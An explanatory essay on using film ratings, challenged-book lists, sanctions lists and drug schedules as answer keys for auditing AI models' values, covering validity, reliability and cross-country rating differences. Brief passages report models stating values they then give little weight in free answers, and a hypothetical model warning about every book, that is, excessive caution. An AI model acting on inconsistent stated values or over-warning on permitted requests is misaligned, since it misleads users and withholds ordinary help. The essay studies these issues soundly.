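# Film ratings, banned-book lists and sanctions lists as answer keys for auditing AI values

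## What institutional lists are and how they become answer keys

In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six language models seventeen questions about 400 books, half of them from the American Library Association's lists of books that people have tried to have removed from libraries. In one question, a parent says a 14-year-old wants to read a book and asks whether to allow it. A researcher can then check whether the reply contains warnings and whether the book is on the lists.

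An institutional list is a classification that a board, an association or a government makes for its own purposes, such as film age ratings, banned-book lists or government sanctions lists. The listing body is the institution that makes and maintains the list. When a researcher reuses an entry to evaluate an AI system, the entry becomes a borrowed label. The labels against which the researcher scores a model's outputs form the answer key. The usual term in machine-learning papers is "ground truth", which is too strong for many lists.

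A value audit tests which norms a model's behaviour follows, not what the model knows or can do. Many studies that use institutional lists test knowledge or ability instead. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), for instance, tests whether models that a bank can run on its own machines can follow a set policy to clear sanctions alerts, the flags raised when a customer's name resembles a listed one. The result helps show whether a bank could trust the models with the job, but not whether a model would be reluctant to help a sanctioned person when nobody has given it a policy to apply.

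Even a test that is plainly about values has to specify which behaviour counts. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave the same 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations in three formats, asking them to rate a single response, choose between two, or write a free answer. In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, picked a different response in all eight head-to-head comparisons, and wrote a free answer about legal options and safety. The researchers also ranked ten basic values for each model in each format. Among the 17 configurations with complete data, the median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. A model can evidently recognise a value, and endorse it when asked, without giving it much weight in what it writes. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language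 Models* (2026) examines a similar gap between the socially desirable values that models state and the advice they then give.

The construct is the property that the evaluator wants to measure, such as harmfulness or suitability for a child. Evaluators cannot observe a construct directly in a model or a novel, so they use the borrowed label as a substitute.

### Three kinds of list

Film boards rate films by the age of audience they suit, mainly to help parents choose. According to the BBFC's *What We Do*, the British Board of Film Classification, an independent non-profit founded in 1912, rates cinema films on behalf of the local authorities that license cinemas, physical video under a 1984 statute, and streamed video under a voluntary scheme. It revises its guidelines every four to five years after consulting the public, most recently 12,000 people in 2023. The Motion Picture Association,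 the big studios' trade body, runs the voluntary American system. According to its *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), a board of parents watches each film in full and aims for the rating that most American parents would give. The board's ratings include PG-13, which cautions parents about material that may be unsuitable for children under 13.

The American Library Association compiles its list of challenged books from library staff reports and news stories, with no panel assessing the books, and publishes the results for library workers and the public (*Banned & Challenged Books*). The American Library Association (2026) defines a challenge as an attempt to have an item removed from a library, or access to it restricted, because a person or group objects, so a challenged book may still be on the shelf. The association counted 4,235 challenged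 titles in 2025. It campaigns against removals, so it generally takes the side of the books on its list, roughly the reverse of a film board's position.

PEN America, a free-expression organisation, keeps a separate count of removals from public schools. The Free Speech Center's *PEN America* (2026) reports that the latest annual total covers 7,370 works and includes books that schools pulled only briefly, whereas the library association counts only permanent removals as bans. The choice of count can change whether an audit treats a book as listed or unlisted. *Jane Eyre*, which Yu and colleagues placed among their unlisted books, entered PEN America's count for the first time in October 2026.

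Sanctions lists name people and organisations that others may not do business with. The best known is the Specially Designated Nationals list, kept by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). According to OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists*, it covers people and companies that act for targeted countries, along with terrorists, drug traffickers and others. Officially adding a name to such a list is called designation. It blocks the party's assets and generally bars Americans from dealing with them, so the lists' main readers are banks, exporters and anyone else who has to check customers' names.

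There are many such lists. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a benchmark for matching names across databases, draws on 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. Its data comes from OpenSanctions, a company that merges these lists into one database. Despite its name, the database also includes politicians, as well as firms that governments have barred from public contracts. A researcher who labeled every name in it as sanctioned would mislabel people who are listed only because they hold office.

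### Why researchers borrow

The obvious reason to use institutional lists as answer keys is that they save researchers the work of labelling. *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) has 1,012 films with an official rating from each of ten countries, which gives 10,120 labels without the team having to judge any films. By comparison, Chetvergov and colleagues collected three new annotations on each of 200 responses, 600 in all, for the human check on their free-text answers. Sanctions data is even easier to get, since OFAC offers its whole list for download as XML, CSV, fixed-width text or PDF.

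Borrowing a list still takes work, because someone has to match its entries to the items under test. Nayeem and colleagues started with 6,186 films and dropped about five in six to get a set with complete ratings, subtitles and other data. This work is clerical and mostly automatic, and its cost grows far more slowly than the cost of paying annotators.

A second attraction is that the labels come from outside the research team. If an auditor personally decides which novels are controversial and then reports that a model treats them differently, readers may suspect that the choice of novels produced the result. Yu and colleagues say they chose the challenge record because it identifies contested books without relying on their own view of what is sensitive, and because other people keep it up to date. Pointing to the list would not be enough, though, since the auditor still decides which listed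 books to sample and, more importantly, which unlisted books to compare them with.

A list made outside the research team may still depend on AI. The Free Speech Center reports that PEN America has found school administrators increasingly relying on AI to decide which books to pull. Some entries in a count of removed books may now reflect a language model's output, and an auditor who scores another model against those entries is partly measuring whether the two models agree.

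Institutions are also accountable for their labels. An anonymous annotator who mislabels a film hears no more about it, but a ratings board hears from the distributor, and the Motion Picture Association lets film-makers appeal. A wrong sanctions designation freezes somebody's money. People who expect complaints have reason to take care, and they usually work from published criteria that an auditor can read. The argument is weaker for challenged books. The library association is accountable for whether a complaint took place, but it never endorsed the complaint, and the person who made it may have read little of the book.

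### Three ways to use a list

In the simplest design, the list is an answer key that the model should reproduce. Nayeem and colleagues give a model a film's subtitles, ask it to predict the film's rating in a given country, and count the prediction as correct when it matches the official rating.

A contrast set pairs listed items with unlisted ones so that researchers can compare how a model treats the two groups. The restricted-books study, for example, compares 200 listed books with 200 unlisted ones, matched by era and genre. The result is the difference between the two groups' rates, and no single reply is right or wrong.

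The third use is as a limit on the model's replies. In October 2025 Meta said that its AI should not give teenagers replies that "would feel out of place in a PG-13 movie", as Quartz reported in *Instagram will let parents block their kids from talking to 'AI characters'*.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a researcher asks a model about 100 listed and 100 unlisted books, and the model adds a warning to 60 of the listed books and 45 of the unlisted ones.

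- **As an answer key**, where the right behaviour is to warn about listed books and no others, the model is correct on 60 listed and 55 unlisted books. That is 115 out of 200, or 57.5%, not much better than tossing a coin.
- **As a contrast set**, the gap is 60% minus 45%, or 15 percentage points. With samples of this size that is a noticeable difference in treatment.
- **As a limit**, where the rule is never to discuss a listed book without a warning, the model broke the rule 40 times in 100. The 45 warnings on unlisted books do not enter into it.

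A second model that attaches a warning to every book would score 50% against the answer key, show a gap of zero in the contrast set, and never break the limit. The first model looks better on two of the measures and far worse on the third, even though the books and the list are the same. A limit catches errors in only one direction, so an auditor who uses one needs a separate check for excessive caution.

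The three uses also require different things of the list. An answer key must label every item correctly, because a wrong label causes a good answer to be counted as a mistake or a bad one as a success. A contrast set can contain a fair number of odd entries, as long as its two groups differ on average in the respect the auditor cares about and differ little in other respects. A limit needs only its boundary to be in the right place, so a PG-13 limit can work even if the board cannot reliably tell a G film from a PG one.

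### Validity and reliability

Whether a borrowed label is fit for any of these uses depends on its validity and reliability, two concepts that educational testing worked out long before language models existed. A measurement is valid if it captures what the person using it claims. A mathematics exam full of long, wordy problems may end up measuring how well pupils read. A pupil who is good at arithmetic but new to English would then get a low mark, which the school would mistake for weakness in mathematics. A measurement is reliable if it would come out the same a second time. If two teachers mark the same essay by the same criteria and one gives it an A and the other a C, the mark depends too much on who marked it.

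A film rating is reliable if a second panel, working under the same rules, would give the film the same rating. Disagreement between countries is weaker evidence of unreliability than it looks, because each country's board may be consistently applying a different standard. Lists of challenged books have no rating panel, so the closest test is whether a second compiler, given the same reports and press cuttings, would list the same titles. This tests the record-keeping and involves no judgement of the books.

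A label can be highly reliable and still lack validity, just as bathroom scales can read two kilos heavy every morning. If an answer key has a systematic fault, a researcher can rerun the evaluation a hundred times and get consistent, precise scores that are wrong. Adding more items does not help, because they carry the same fault.

The National Academies' *Tests as Measurements*, a chapter on high-stakes school testing, describes two main ways a test can lack validity. It can leave out important parts of the construct it is meant to measure, or it can measure things outside that construct. Borrowed labels can fail in both ways. An American sanctions list covers only part of a construct like "dangerous actor", because it leaves out anyone the US government has not designated, however badly that person behaves. The record of book challenges reflects political organisation as well as content.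 A title can be listed because a campaign circulated its name. By the American Library Association's count, pressure groups, officials and other decision makers started 92% of book challenges in 2025, and individual parents started under 3%.

On this account, validity belongs only to a particular inference from a test score, and the National Academies hold that anyone who uses an existing test for a new purpose has to validate it again for that purpose. Borrowing a label to audit an AI is such a change of purpose. The Motion Picture Association reports that over 90% of parents say its ratings help them make better viewing choices. That is decent evidence that the ratings work as the board intended, to help parents decide about films. It is very little evidence that PG-13 marks the right boundary for a chatbot's reply to a 14-year-old, who can ask a follow-up question.

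## Stating what the label is supposed to measure

An audit that borrows labels begins with an observation, for instance that a model's ratings match a film board's on 80% of films, and ends with a claim about the model's values. Getting from one to the other takes several assumptions, which researchers often leave unstated. For a test built on age ratings, the whole chain runs:

1. The model's answers match the board's ratings more often than guessing would.
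2. The model worked out its answers from what is in the films and did not simply remember the ratings.
3. The ratings track the construct, which here is suitability for a child of a given age.
4. The model matched the ratings because it gives weight to that suitability, and not only because the prompt told it to apply the board's rule.
5. The model gives suitability the same weight in the situations the audit is about, such as answering a child's question.

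Conclusion: the model acts on a value, roughly that children should not see material that is unsuitable for them.

The score alone can establish only step 1. An auditor who is 80% sure of each of the other four steps, and thinks they are independent, should be about 41% sure that all four are true. If any step is false, the model might still have the value, but the test would not be evidence that it does.

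*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends that anyone who builds a benchmark justify each step from defining the thing measured to making the final claim. Its 29 expert reviewers read 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of measuring what they claimed to measure. Most papers (78.2%) defined their target, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, often including those in alignment benchmarks, which have targets such as "harmlessness". The percentages are approximate because the reviewers' agreement on the 46 papers they read twice was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

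The review also found that 38.2% of benchmarks used human exams or other existing material, and it gives the AIME, an American mathematics competition, as an example of how this can go wrong. The AIME forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. That suits the competition, but it means a model's AIME score is weak evidence of how well the model handles large numbers.

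### Knowing the list, applying the rule, sharing the value

When a model gives the same answer as a list, it may have memorized the list, be applying the listing body's rule, or share the value behind the rule. *The King's Speech*, the 2010 drama about George VI's stammer, is a useful test case because the British board rated it twice.

The BBFC first gave the film a 15. Its guidelines required strong language at 12A to be infrequent, and in the film the king's therapist prompts him into two outbursts of swearing, which include a dozen uses of one word by TIME magazine's count. The distributor appealed, and the board lowered the rating to 12A. It relied on another clause in the guidelines, against reading the criteria so literally that the result would "confound audience expectations". The board reasoned that the swearing was neither aggressive nor directed at anyone, and that the public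 would understand the decision.

Suppose a model outputs 12A. It may be repeating the rating from its training data, since the BBFC publishes it online and the press covered the appeal. In that case, the agreement shows only that the model was trained on text about the film. Disguising the film or using a newer one helps to rule this out.

An auditor could test whether the model can apply the rule by giving it the guidelines and a description of the film without the title or names. A model that only counts the swear words will rate the film 15, which was the board's own first rating but is now an error in the answer key. A model that also considers the clause about literal readings will rate it 12A. A stricter test would change the scene so that the king shouts the same words at his wife, which should raise the rating.

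Changing the rule should change the model's answer too. The American Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) normally allows one use of the word in a PG-13 film and occasionally two or three, according to its published descriptors. *The King's Speech* got an R in the United States, and received a PG-13 only for a version that reportedly had the words muted (Los Angeles Times, *MPAA awards PG-13 rating to alternative version of 'The King's Speech'*, 2011). A model that answers 12A under the British rule and R under the American one is good at following rules, but we still don't know which standard, if either, it would follow when nobody supplies one.

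The value behind the British decision seems to be that swearing matters most when it is aggressive or aimed at someone. To test whether a model shares that value, an auditor has to use tasks that don't involve a rating. For example, a parent might ask whether the film would upset a 12-year-old, or a pupil with a stammer might want help writing a scene set in speech therapy. A model that shares the value should treat the therapeutic swearing as a minor issue, and milder words that one child uses to bully another as a more serious one.

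People can follow a rule without sharing its values. Tom Hooper, who directed *The King's Speech*, was appalled by its American R rating and complained that the boundaries for violence kept moving back, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The MPAA cracks down on bad language in The King's Speech* (2010). Someone who agreed with Hooper could still learn to predict American ratings accurately, and would then do well on a test that used them as its answer key.

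### What each kind of validity asks of a borrowed label

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought social science methods for checking measurements to computer science. They distinguish a construct from its operationalization, meaning the observable quantities that stand in for the construct and the assumptions that connect them to it. They argue that many of the harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization.

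Two of their main examples use records made for other purposes. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrest records include innocent people and omit offenders whom the police never caught. Some American health systems used an algorithm that relied on patients' past costs to decide who most needed extra care. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care, and in one system only 18% of the patients the algorithm selected were Black. Even if the arrest records and bills were accurate, they could be misleading measures of reoffending and need.

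Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity. Content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity are the most useful for judging a borrowed label.

**Content validity** is the extent to which a measure covers all of the construct and nothing else. An auditor can check a borrowed label by comparing the listing body's criteria, line by line, with a written definition of the construct and noting what is missing and what is extra. The American film ratings fail this check if the construct is suitability. CARA's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) leave the final judgement to the parent, whereas an auditor who uses PG-13 to mean "suitable for a 13-year-old" attributes that judgement to the board.

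Many constructs are also contested, meaning that reasonable people understand them differently. Suitability might mean that a film will not frighten a child, teach the child bad habits, or embarrass the parents. Jacobs and Wallach think auditors have to state which meaning they are using, but do not have to settle the dispute.

**Convergent validity** is agreement with other, already validated measures of the same construct. An auditor can check this by comparing a sample of the borrowed labels with labels from a separate source. The British and American ratings of *The King's Speech*, for example, disagree. A 13-year-old could see the uncut film alone in a British cinema but needed an adult in an American one, although both boards were rating it with children in mind. Agreement can mislead as well. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of any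 other tool that relied on arrests, which would hide the flaw they share. Two lists compiled from the same press reports would have the same problem.

The companion check, discriminant validity, is whether the label correlates with things it should not. In a review of *The King's Speech*, Simon Dillon recounts a complaint by Stephen Woolley, who produced *Made in Dagenham*, that the BBFC had turned down a similar appeal over swearing because his film was about working-class women. One producer's complaint is weak evidence, but an auditor could test it by comparing the ratings of films with similar language and different subjects. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both convergent and discriminant checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

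**Predictive validity** is how well a measurement predicts something that should be related to the construct but wasn't used to make the measurement. In the health-care case, Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. For a film rating, an auditor could check whether it predicts how children of the relevant age react to a sample of films.

The audit's own score needs the same check, since step 5 of the chain is a prediction about how the model will behave elsewhere. Chetvergov and colleagues compared three ways of asking models about values. In 10 of the 17 configurations with usable data, a model's ratings of single responses reliably predicted its later choices between two responses. They did not have enough data for any configuration to conclude that a model's ratings and its free answers reflect the same values. They therefore attach a separate, narrow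 claim to each kind of observation, and a borrowed-label audit could do the same. A film test can support a claim such as "Given the BBFC's guidelines and an anonymous description, the model picks the board's rating 80% of the time."

### Spotting a feature and finding a violation

Some lists record what an item contains, and others record a judgement that it breaks a standard. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people's judgements of whether an item breaks a rule do not simply follow from whether it contains what the rule forbids. People would not necessarily judge that a film labelled as containing strong language breaks a rule against strong language.

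The researchers wrote four simple codes covering dress, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each code forbade three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers used 2,000 photographs or short texts and recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Twenty people per item answered only whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. If a person ticked at least one feature, the researchers counted that person's answer as a violation. Another twenty people saw the code, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

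People who were looking for features produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 for clothing and comments. It was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals, and for 63% of the meals that people found hard to agree on. Telling the people looking for features what the judgement was for, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not close the gap. One explanation the researchers offer is that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone.

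Models trained on feature labels were less accurate at predicting people's direct judgements than models trained on those judgements, and they flagged too many violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels.

The experiment is a limited guide to value audits. The rules were invented, the workers came from one platform, and the effect was weakest for text, which most such audits use. Only 3.5% of the comments showed a significant difference. But the error was consistently in one direction, so an auditor can plan for it. Suppose that people judging directly would find 40 violations in 100 meals, and a key derived from features lists 57. A model that judges exactly as those people do can then score at most 83%, and it will appear too lenient.

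Film boards publish both features and judgements about the same film. The BBFC's advice that *The King's Speech* contains strong language records a feature, while its 12A rating is a judgement that takes context into account. An auditor who labels every film carrying that advice as unsuitable for a 12-year-old repeats the study's feature condition. Some ratings may fall in between, since Australian Classification's *How a rating is decided* explains that approved software can rate content using logic rules and algorithms. The only judgement in a record of a book challenge is the objector's.

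### Drug laws as a measure of harm

Drug laws sort substances into ranked classes that could be used as labels for harmfulness, but in Britain the classes were almost uncorrelated with specialists' harm scores. For *Drug harms in the UK*, Nutt, King and Phillips (2010) had a panel of specialists score 20 drugs in a one-day workshop. The panel scored each drug from 0 to 100 on 16 criteria, nine for harm to the user and seven for harm to others, and then weighted the criteria by importance. Alcohol was the most harmful drug overall. The correlation between the scores and the drugs' legal classes was 0.04.

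Broman and colleagues (2026), in *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms*, repeated the exercise in the United States with 17 experts, 19 drugs and 18 criteria. The correlation between the experts' ratings and the federal schedules was −0.26, which is hard to tell from zero with so few drugs. Without alcohol, tobacco and electronic cigarettes, which the schedules leave out, the published scores still give a negative correlation of about −0.28. Six of the drugs are in Schedule I, the strictest category, and seven are in Schedule II. If an auditor paired each Schedule I drug with each Schedule II drug, asked which was more harmful, and always counted the Schedule I drug as the right answer, a model that agreed completely with the panel would get 5 of the 42 pairs right.

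The British and American drug labels fail to match harm for different reasons. *Estimating drug harms* says the British classes were meant to rank drugs by relative harm, with drugs moving up or down as evidence came in, but few have moved. The American schedules were never based on harm alone, because they also consider whether a drug has an accepted medical use. The panel scored magic mushrooms 3 out of 100 and fentanyl 90, yet mushrooms are in Schedule I and fentanyl is in Schedule II because doctors prescribe it. An auditor could find the American problem by reading the criteria, but for the British classes would also have to check how rarely the labels change.

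Critics of the British study also object to the expert scores. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, point out that the panel scored harm to users per person but harm to others mostly across society as a whole, and then added the two. Tobacco scored 26 and the sedative GHB scored 19, although Britain had 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 GHB users. They also argue that the weights are value judgements, and that the public may not share the experts' values. According to Medical Xpress (2011), Nutt replied to such criticism that the analysis "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful", and that politicians already reduce each drug's harms to one point on a scale whenever they classify it.

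The American panel partly met the first objection by including the number of people affected in its scores for harm to users. The 0.87 correlation between its results and the British ones is weaker support than it looks, because the panel adapted the British method and Phillips, a co-author of the British study, ran the meeting. The bottom of the ranking is more reliable, since mushrooms, LSD and three other drugs stayed in the last five places even when the researchers ignored harm to users. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident that Schedule I is a poor label for harmfulness, without trusting the panel's exact scores.

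### Does a public procedure make better norms?

The dispute over weights suggests a defence of borrowed labels. Somebody's values have to go into an answer key, and a public body may have a better claim to supply them than a research team or the workers it pays. Nobody chose Mechanical Turk workers to represent the public, and annotators are not accountable for their labels in the ways that boards are. Some boards also work under a legal mandate. Australian law, for example, requires ratings to follow a national code, one principle of which is that adults should be able to see what they want. Balagopalan and colleagues themselves say that normative judgements are likely to vary between groups and cultures, and that it matters who makes them.

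This is a good argument when the audit is meant to measure the same thing the institution decided. A British cinema that wants software to predict BBFC ratings should use BBFC ratings as its answer key. Annotators who thought *The King's Speech* deserved a 15 would be wrong about the rating, because the board has the authority to set it. Likewise, a bank has to treat a designated company as designated, whatever its staff think of the evidence.

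The argument is much weaker once the question changes. The procedure gives a body the right to make a particular decision, and good reasons for that decision may be unrelated to what the auditor wants to measure. Caulkins and colleagues explain that a ban on alcohol would be tremendously costly because tens of millions of people already drink, whereas a ban on a rarely used drug is cheap to enforce. A legislature could therefore properly permit the more harmful of two drugs. They conclude that a poor match between harm scores and the law is not in itself evidence of bad policy. By the same reasoning, the law's legitimacy is not evidence that its drug classes measure harm.

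Using film ratings to audit a chatbot also changes who can influence the procedure. The British public and film distributors have a say at the BBFC. A chatbot's users may live anywhere, and neither they nor the developer can appeal to the board when an auditor applies its ratings to the chatbot's conversations. The board argued for the 12A partly on the grounds that the public would understand it. That is a sensible consideration for a film board, but it has no obvious bearing on what a model should tell a teenager.

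Film ratings can still be evidence of what the British public accepts in a cinema, which a handful of anonymous annotators can't provide. But an auditor can ask annotators the audit's exact question, which no existing list was made to answer.

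## How film, television and game ratings are made and how far they agree

The American, British and French film boards apply different tests. CARA tries to match the views of most American parents, and Britain's BBFC applies guidelines based on public consultation. A French commission advises a minister on whether to bar children below a certain age from seeing a film.

### How the American board reaches a rating

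CARA has eight to thirteen raters, all of them parents. According to MPAA's *G is for Golden* (2018), a history that the Motion Picture Association published under its old initials, most raters must have a child aged 5 to 15 when they join, can serve for up to seven years, and may not have ties to the film industry. The chair recruits them from around the country, but they all live in Los Angeles while they serve. A rating takes four steps:

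1. The producer submits the finished film and pays a fee that depends on the film's cost and the company's size.
2. The raters watch the whole film together, and each one votes before any discussion.
3. A senior rater leads a discussion, and the group settles the rating by simple majority, according to CARA's *Frequently asked questions*. It also agrees on a descriptor, a short phrase that gives the reasons for the rating.
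4. The producer accepts the rating, re-edits the film and resubmits it, or appeals. Companies outside the association can also release the film without a rating.

CARA's rules are much more exact about drugs and swearing than about violence. Any drug use requires at least a PG-13. A second use of the F-word requires an R, unless two-thirds of the raters think that most parents would accept a PG-13 in the circumstances. For violence, CARA says only that a PG-13 film will generally not contain violence that is both realistic and extreme or persistent. A model could therefore predict many ratings by counting swear words, so an auditor should check whether it is as accurate on films that CARA restricted for violence.

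Descriptors list only the content that was strong enough to earn the rating. An R-rated film with a descriptor for "sexual content" alone may still contain PG-13 levels of violence, so an auditor can't conclude from the descriptor that the film is non-violent.

A film gets the same R whether five of nine raters or all nine voted for that rating. Because CARA keeps the ballots secret, an auditor can't tell which films were borderline.

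An appeals board, drawn mainly from studios and cinema companies, can lower a rating by a two-thirds vote if it finds the rating "clearly erroneous". Neither side may mention the film's ratings in other countries. By September 2018 CARA had rated 29,791 films, and producers had appealed 428 ratings and won 165 of those appeals. The successful appeals amount to 0.6% of all ratings, but this figure doesn't measure CARA's error rate. Producers can appeal only for a less restrictive rating, so appeals never catch a film that was rated too leniently. A producer who dislikes a rating can also re-edit the film and resubmit it without paying again.

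CARA also surveys parents to check its standards. In 2018, 79% of 1,559 parents were very or extremely concerned about graphic sex scenes in films their child might see, compared with 60% for graphic violence and 56% for the F-word. Although 68% thought the F-word did not belong in PG-13 films at all, when the same parents rated short descriptions of invented films, they started giving an R at about three uses on average. In a 2022 survey, reported in the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings*, parents split evenly between PG-13 and R at five uses. The board's written rule is closer to parents' stated views on the word than to how they rate a film that contains it. Balagopalan and colleagues found a similar gap between noticing a feature and judging that something breaks a rule.

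In April 2026, 83% of parents called the ratings accurate, according to the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Film Ratings Maintain High Trust Among Vast Majority of American Parents* (2026). This overall opinion gives little idea of how many individual ratings parents would dispute, but the 2022 survey allows a rough estimate. About 19% of parents had seen a film in the past year that they thought had the wrong rating, and those parents objected to the ratings of around a quarter of the films they had seen. If they watch about as many films as other parents, then parents overall dispute roughly 5% of the ratings they see.

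### British, French and advisory ratings

The BBFC employs professional classifiers, called compliance officers, while CARA uses a panel of parents. The BBFC's guidelines describe what each rating allows. According to *A Guide to Sex*, for example, a U film is generally unlikely to unsettle a four-year-old. *A Guide to Sexual Violence* allows discreet references to child sexual abuse at 12A but allows scenes of it only at 15 and 18. A distributor can ask the board to reconsider a rating, and a local council can overrule a cinema rating in its own area.

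On streaming services, the company that shows a film may have chosen its BBFC rating. Netflix has rated its own British catalogue under BBFC guidelines for more than five years. Prime Video moved to the same arrangement in July 2025, and the BBFC audits its decisions and trains its staff. An auditor who collects British ratings from streaming sites will therefore get a mixture of the BBFC's judgements and the companies' own. American television channels also generally rate their own programmes, and an industry monitoring board oversees the results.

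In France, nobody may show a film or trailer to the public until the culture minister has licensed it. According to Café des Images' *Introduction à l'exploitation cinématographique indépendante* (2024), a training document for cinema operators, classification committees and then a commission watch each work in full and as a group. Any restriction must be proportionate to the needs of protecting children, whose sensitivity and development vary with age, and of respecting human dignity. According to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, before a reform in 2017 groups of six watched every film, and only the films that a group wanted to restrict went to the full commission, which could recommend a minimum age of 12, 16 or 18.

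People who object to a French rating go to court. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that since March 2017 these cases have started at the administrative court of appeal in Paris and can be appealed to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. Unlike in an American appeal, they can ask for a stricter rating. In 2000, after a campaign group sued, the Conseil d'État cancelled the licence of *Baise-moi*, a violent and sexually explicit film that the minister had restricted to over-16s.

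Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, reviews films, games and apps for parents. Its reviewers recommend a specific minimum age, such as 11, which no cinema enforces. They also score things like role models and educational value, whereas CARA's raters are not allowed to consider a film's quality or social value. The recommended age is therefore closer to what many auditors mean by "suitable for a child", and it is more precise than a five-step scale. However, it is the judgement of one organisation's reviewers, who have no public mandate, and there is no formal appeal. The site also shows the ages that parents and children suggest, so an auditor can quickly find titles that people disagree about.

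### Films cut to fit a rating

Producers often know which rating they want before they submit a film. Some directors have a contract to deliver a particular rating, and CARA's senior raters will discuss a script with them before shooting starts. The commercial pressure is greatest around NC-17, the most restrictive rating. Television advertisements for an NC-17 film generally cannot run before 10 p.m., and some cinemas are reluctant to show it, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2011).

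The rating system influences films as well as describing them. A studio that wants a PG-13 will remove the second F-word, so released films follow the rule more closely than they would if studios weren't aiming for a rating. A model that learns the rule from released films may look very accurate on them but do much worse on scripts or stories whose writers never had a rating in mind.

Because films can be recut, a rating applies to only one version. CARA does not allow a producer to use a certified rating for any other version, and a home release may include a longer cut with a different rating or none. An auditor who pairs the cinema rating with subtitles from an extended edition may give the model dialogue from scenes that the raters never saw. Comparing running times would catch many of these mismatches.

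### How far countries agree

The United States rated both the romantic comedy *My Best Friend's Wedding* (1997) and the monster film *Godzilla* (1998) PG-13. Australia gave the comedy an M, which recommends it for viewers aged 15 and over, and gave *Godzilla* a PG. Sweden passed the comedy for all ages but restricted *Godzilla* to children aged 11 and over. Australia was stricter than Sweden about the comedy but more lenient about *Godzilla*, so no fixed adjustment, such as subtracting three years, would turn one country's ratings into the other's.

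Both examples come from *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings* (Leenders and Eliashberg, 2011), which collected ratings of mainstream, mostly Hollywood films in nine countries between 1996 and 2000. It converted each rating to a minimum age for watching without supervision, counting a PG as 10 and an American R as 17. The average was 14.1 in the United States, 13.0 in Australia, 12.8 in Britain, 10.6 in Sweden, 7.7 in Spain, 2.7 in Italy and 1.6 in France. The samples differ in size, but the gap between France and the United States remains when the same films are compared. The 93 films with a French rating averaged 14.0 in the United States.

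These averages are safer to use than some of the paper's other figures, which do not fit them. The paper reports that 19% of the Italian films were open to all ages. But Italy's lowest age limit was 14, so an average of 2.7 across 26 films means that at most five had a limit. Five out of 26 is 19%, so 19% is probably the share of films that were restricted. The paper's figure of 66% for France is also too low to fit the French average.

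Leenders and Eliashberg then examined what makes ratings stricter. Violence was associated with a minimum age about 3.0 years higher, gore with 2.6 years and sex with 1.7. Boards that included experts in fields such as psychology or paediatrics set minimum ages 8.3 years lower than boards without them, and each extra board member added about 0.2 years to the minimum age. Industry representatives on the board made no clear difference.

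The results for content are more believable than the results for boards. Only France and Italy had experts, and they were also the two most lenient countries, so the supposed effect of expertise could come from anything else that sets those two apart. The model uses six national characteristics to explain differences among only nine countries, and adding more films does not solve that problem. Even the content measures have an American slant, because they come from CARA's descriptors.

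Stephen Follows, in *Which countries care most about sex in movies?*, used a larger and more recent sample of 5,918 films released between 2000 and 2023. For each of 44 countries, he calculated the correlation between films' ratings and the amount of sexual content in them, and he did the same for violence in a companion article. A correlation of 1 would mean ratings rise exactly in step with the content, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

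| Country | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Singapore | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Canada | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| United Kingdom | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Norway | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Denmark | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Sweden | 0.16 | 0.71 |

Japan had the highest correlation for sexual content, at 0.59, while the United States and Britain both had 0.44. The correlations do not measure strictness, because they would stay the same if a board moved every film up one step. They also do not separate the effect of sex from that of violence, and a film with a lot of one may have little of the other. Follows built the content measures partly from information published by the British and American boards, which may inflate the correlations for those two countries.

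Price, Palsson and Gentile (2014) come closer to measuring how much each kind of content counts toward a rating. They took content scores for over 1,000 films from Screen It and Kids in Mind, two review services for parents. Among English-speaking countries, the United States gave the most weight to profanity and the least to violence when assigning a mature rating. Across all countries, the United States and Asian countries gave the most weight to sex, while Scandinavian countries gave the least weight to sex and the most to violence, which is consistent with what the other method found about Scandinavia.

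Price and colleagues call the American approach puzzling because the evidence of harm to children is strongest for violence. But CARA's job is to reflect what parents think, and the parents in its 2018 survey worried more about graphic sex than graphic violence, which makes the approach less puzzling. If an auditor used American ratings as the answer key, a model that protected children according to the evidence on harm would look too strict about violence and too relaxed about swearing. The ten ratings that Nayeem and colleagues collected for each film are best understood as ten separate standards.

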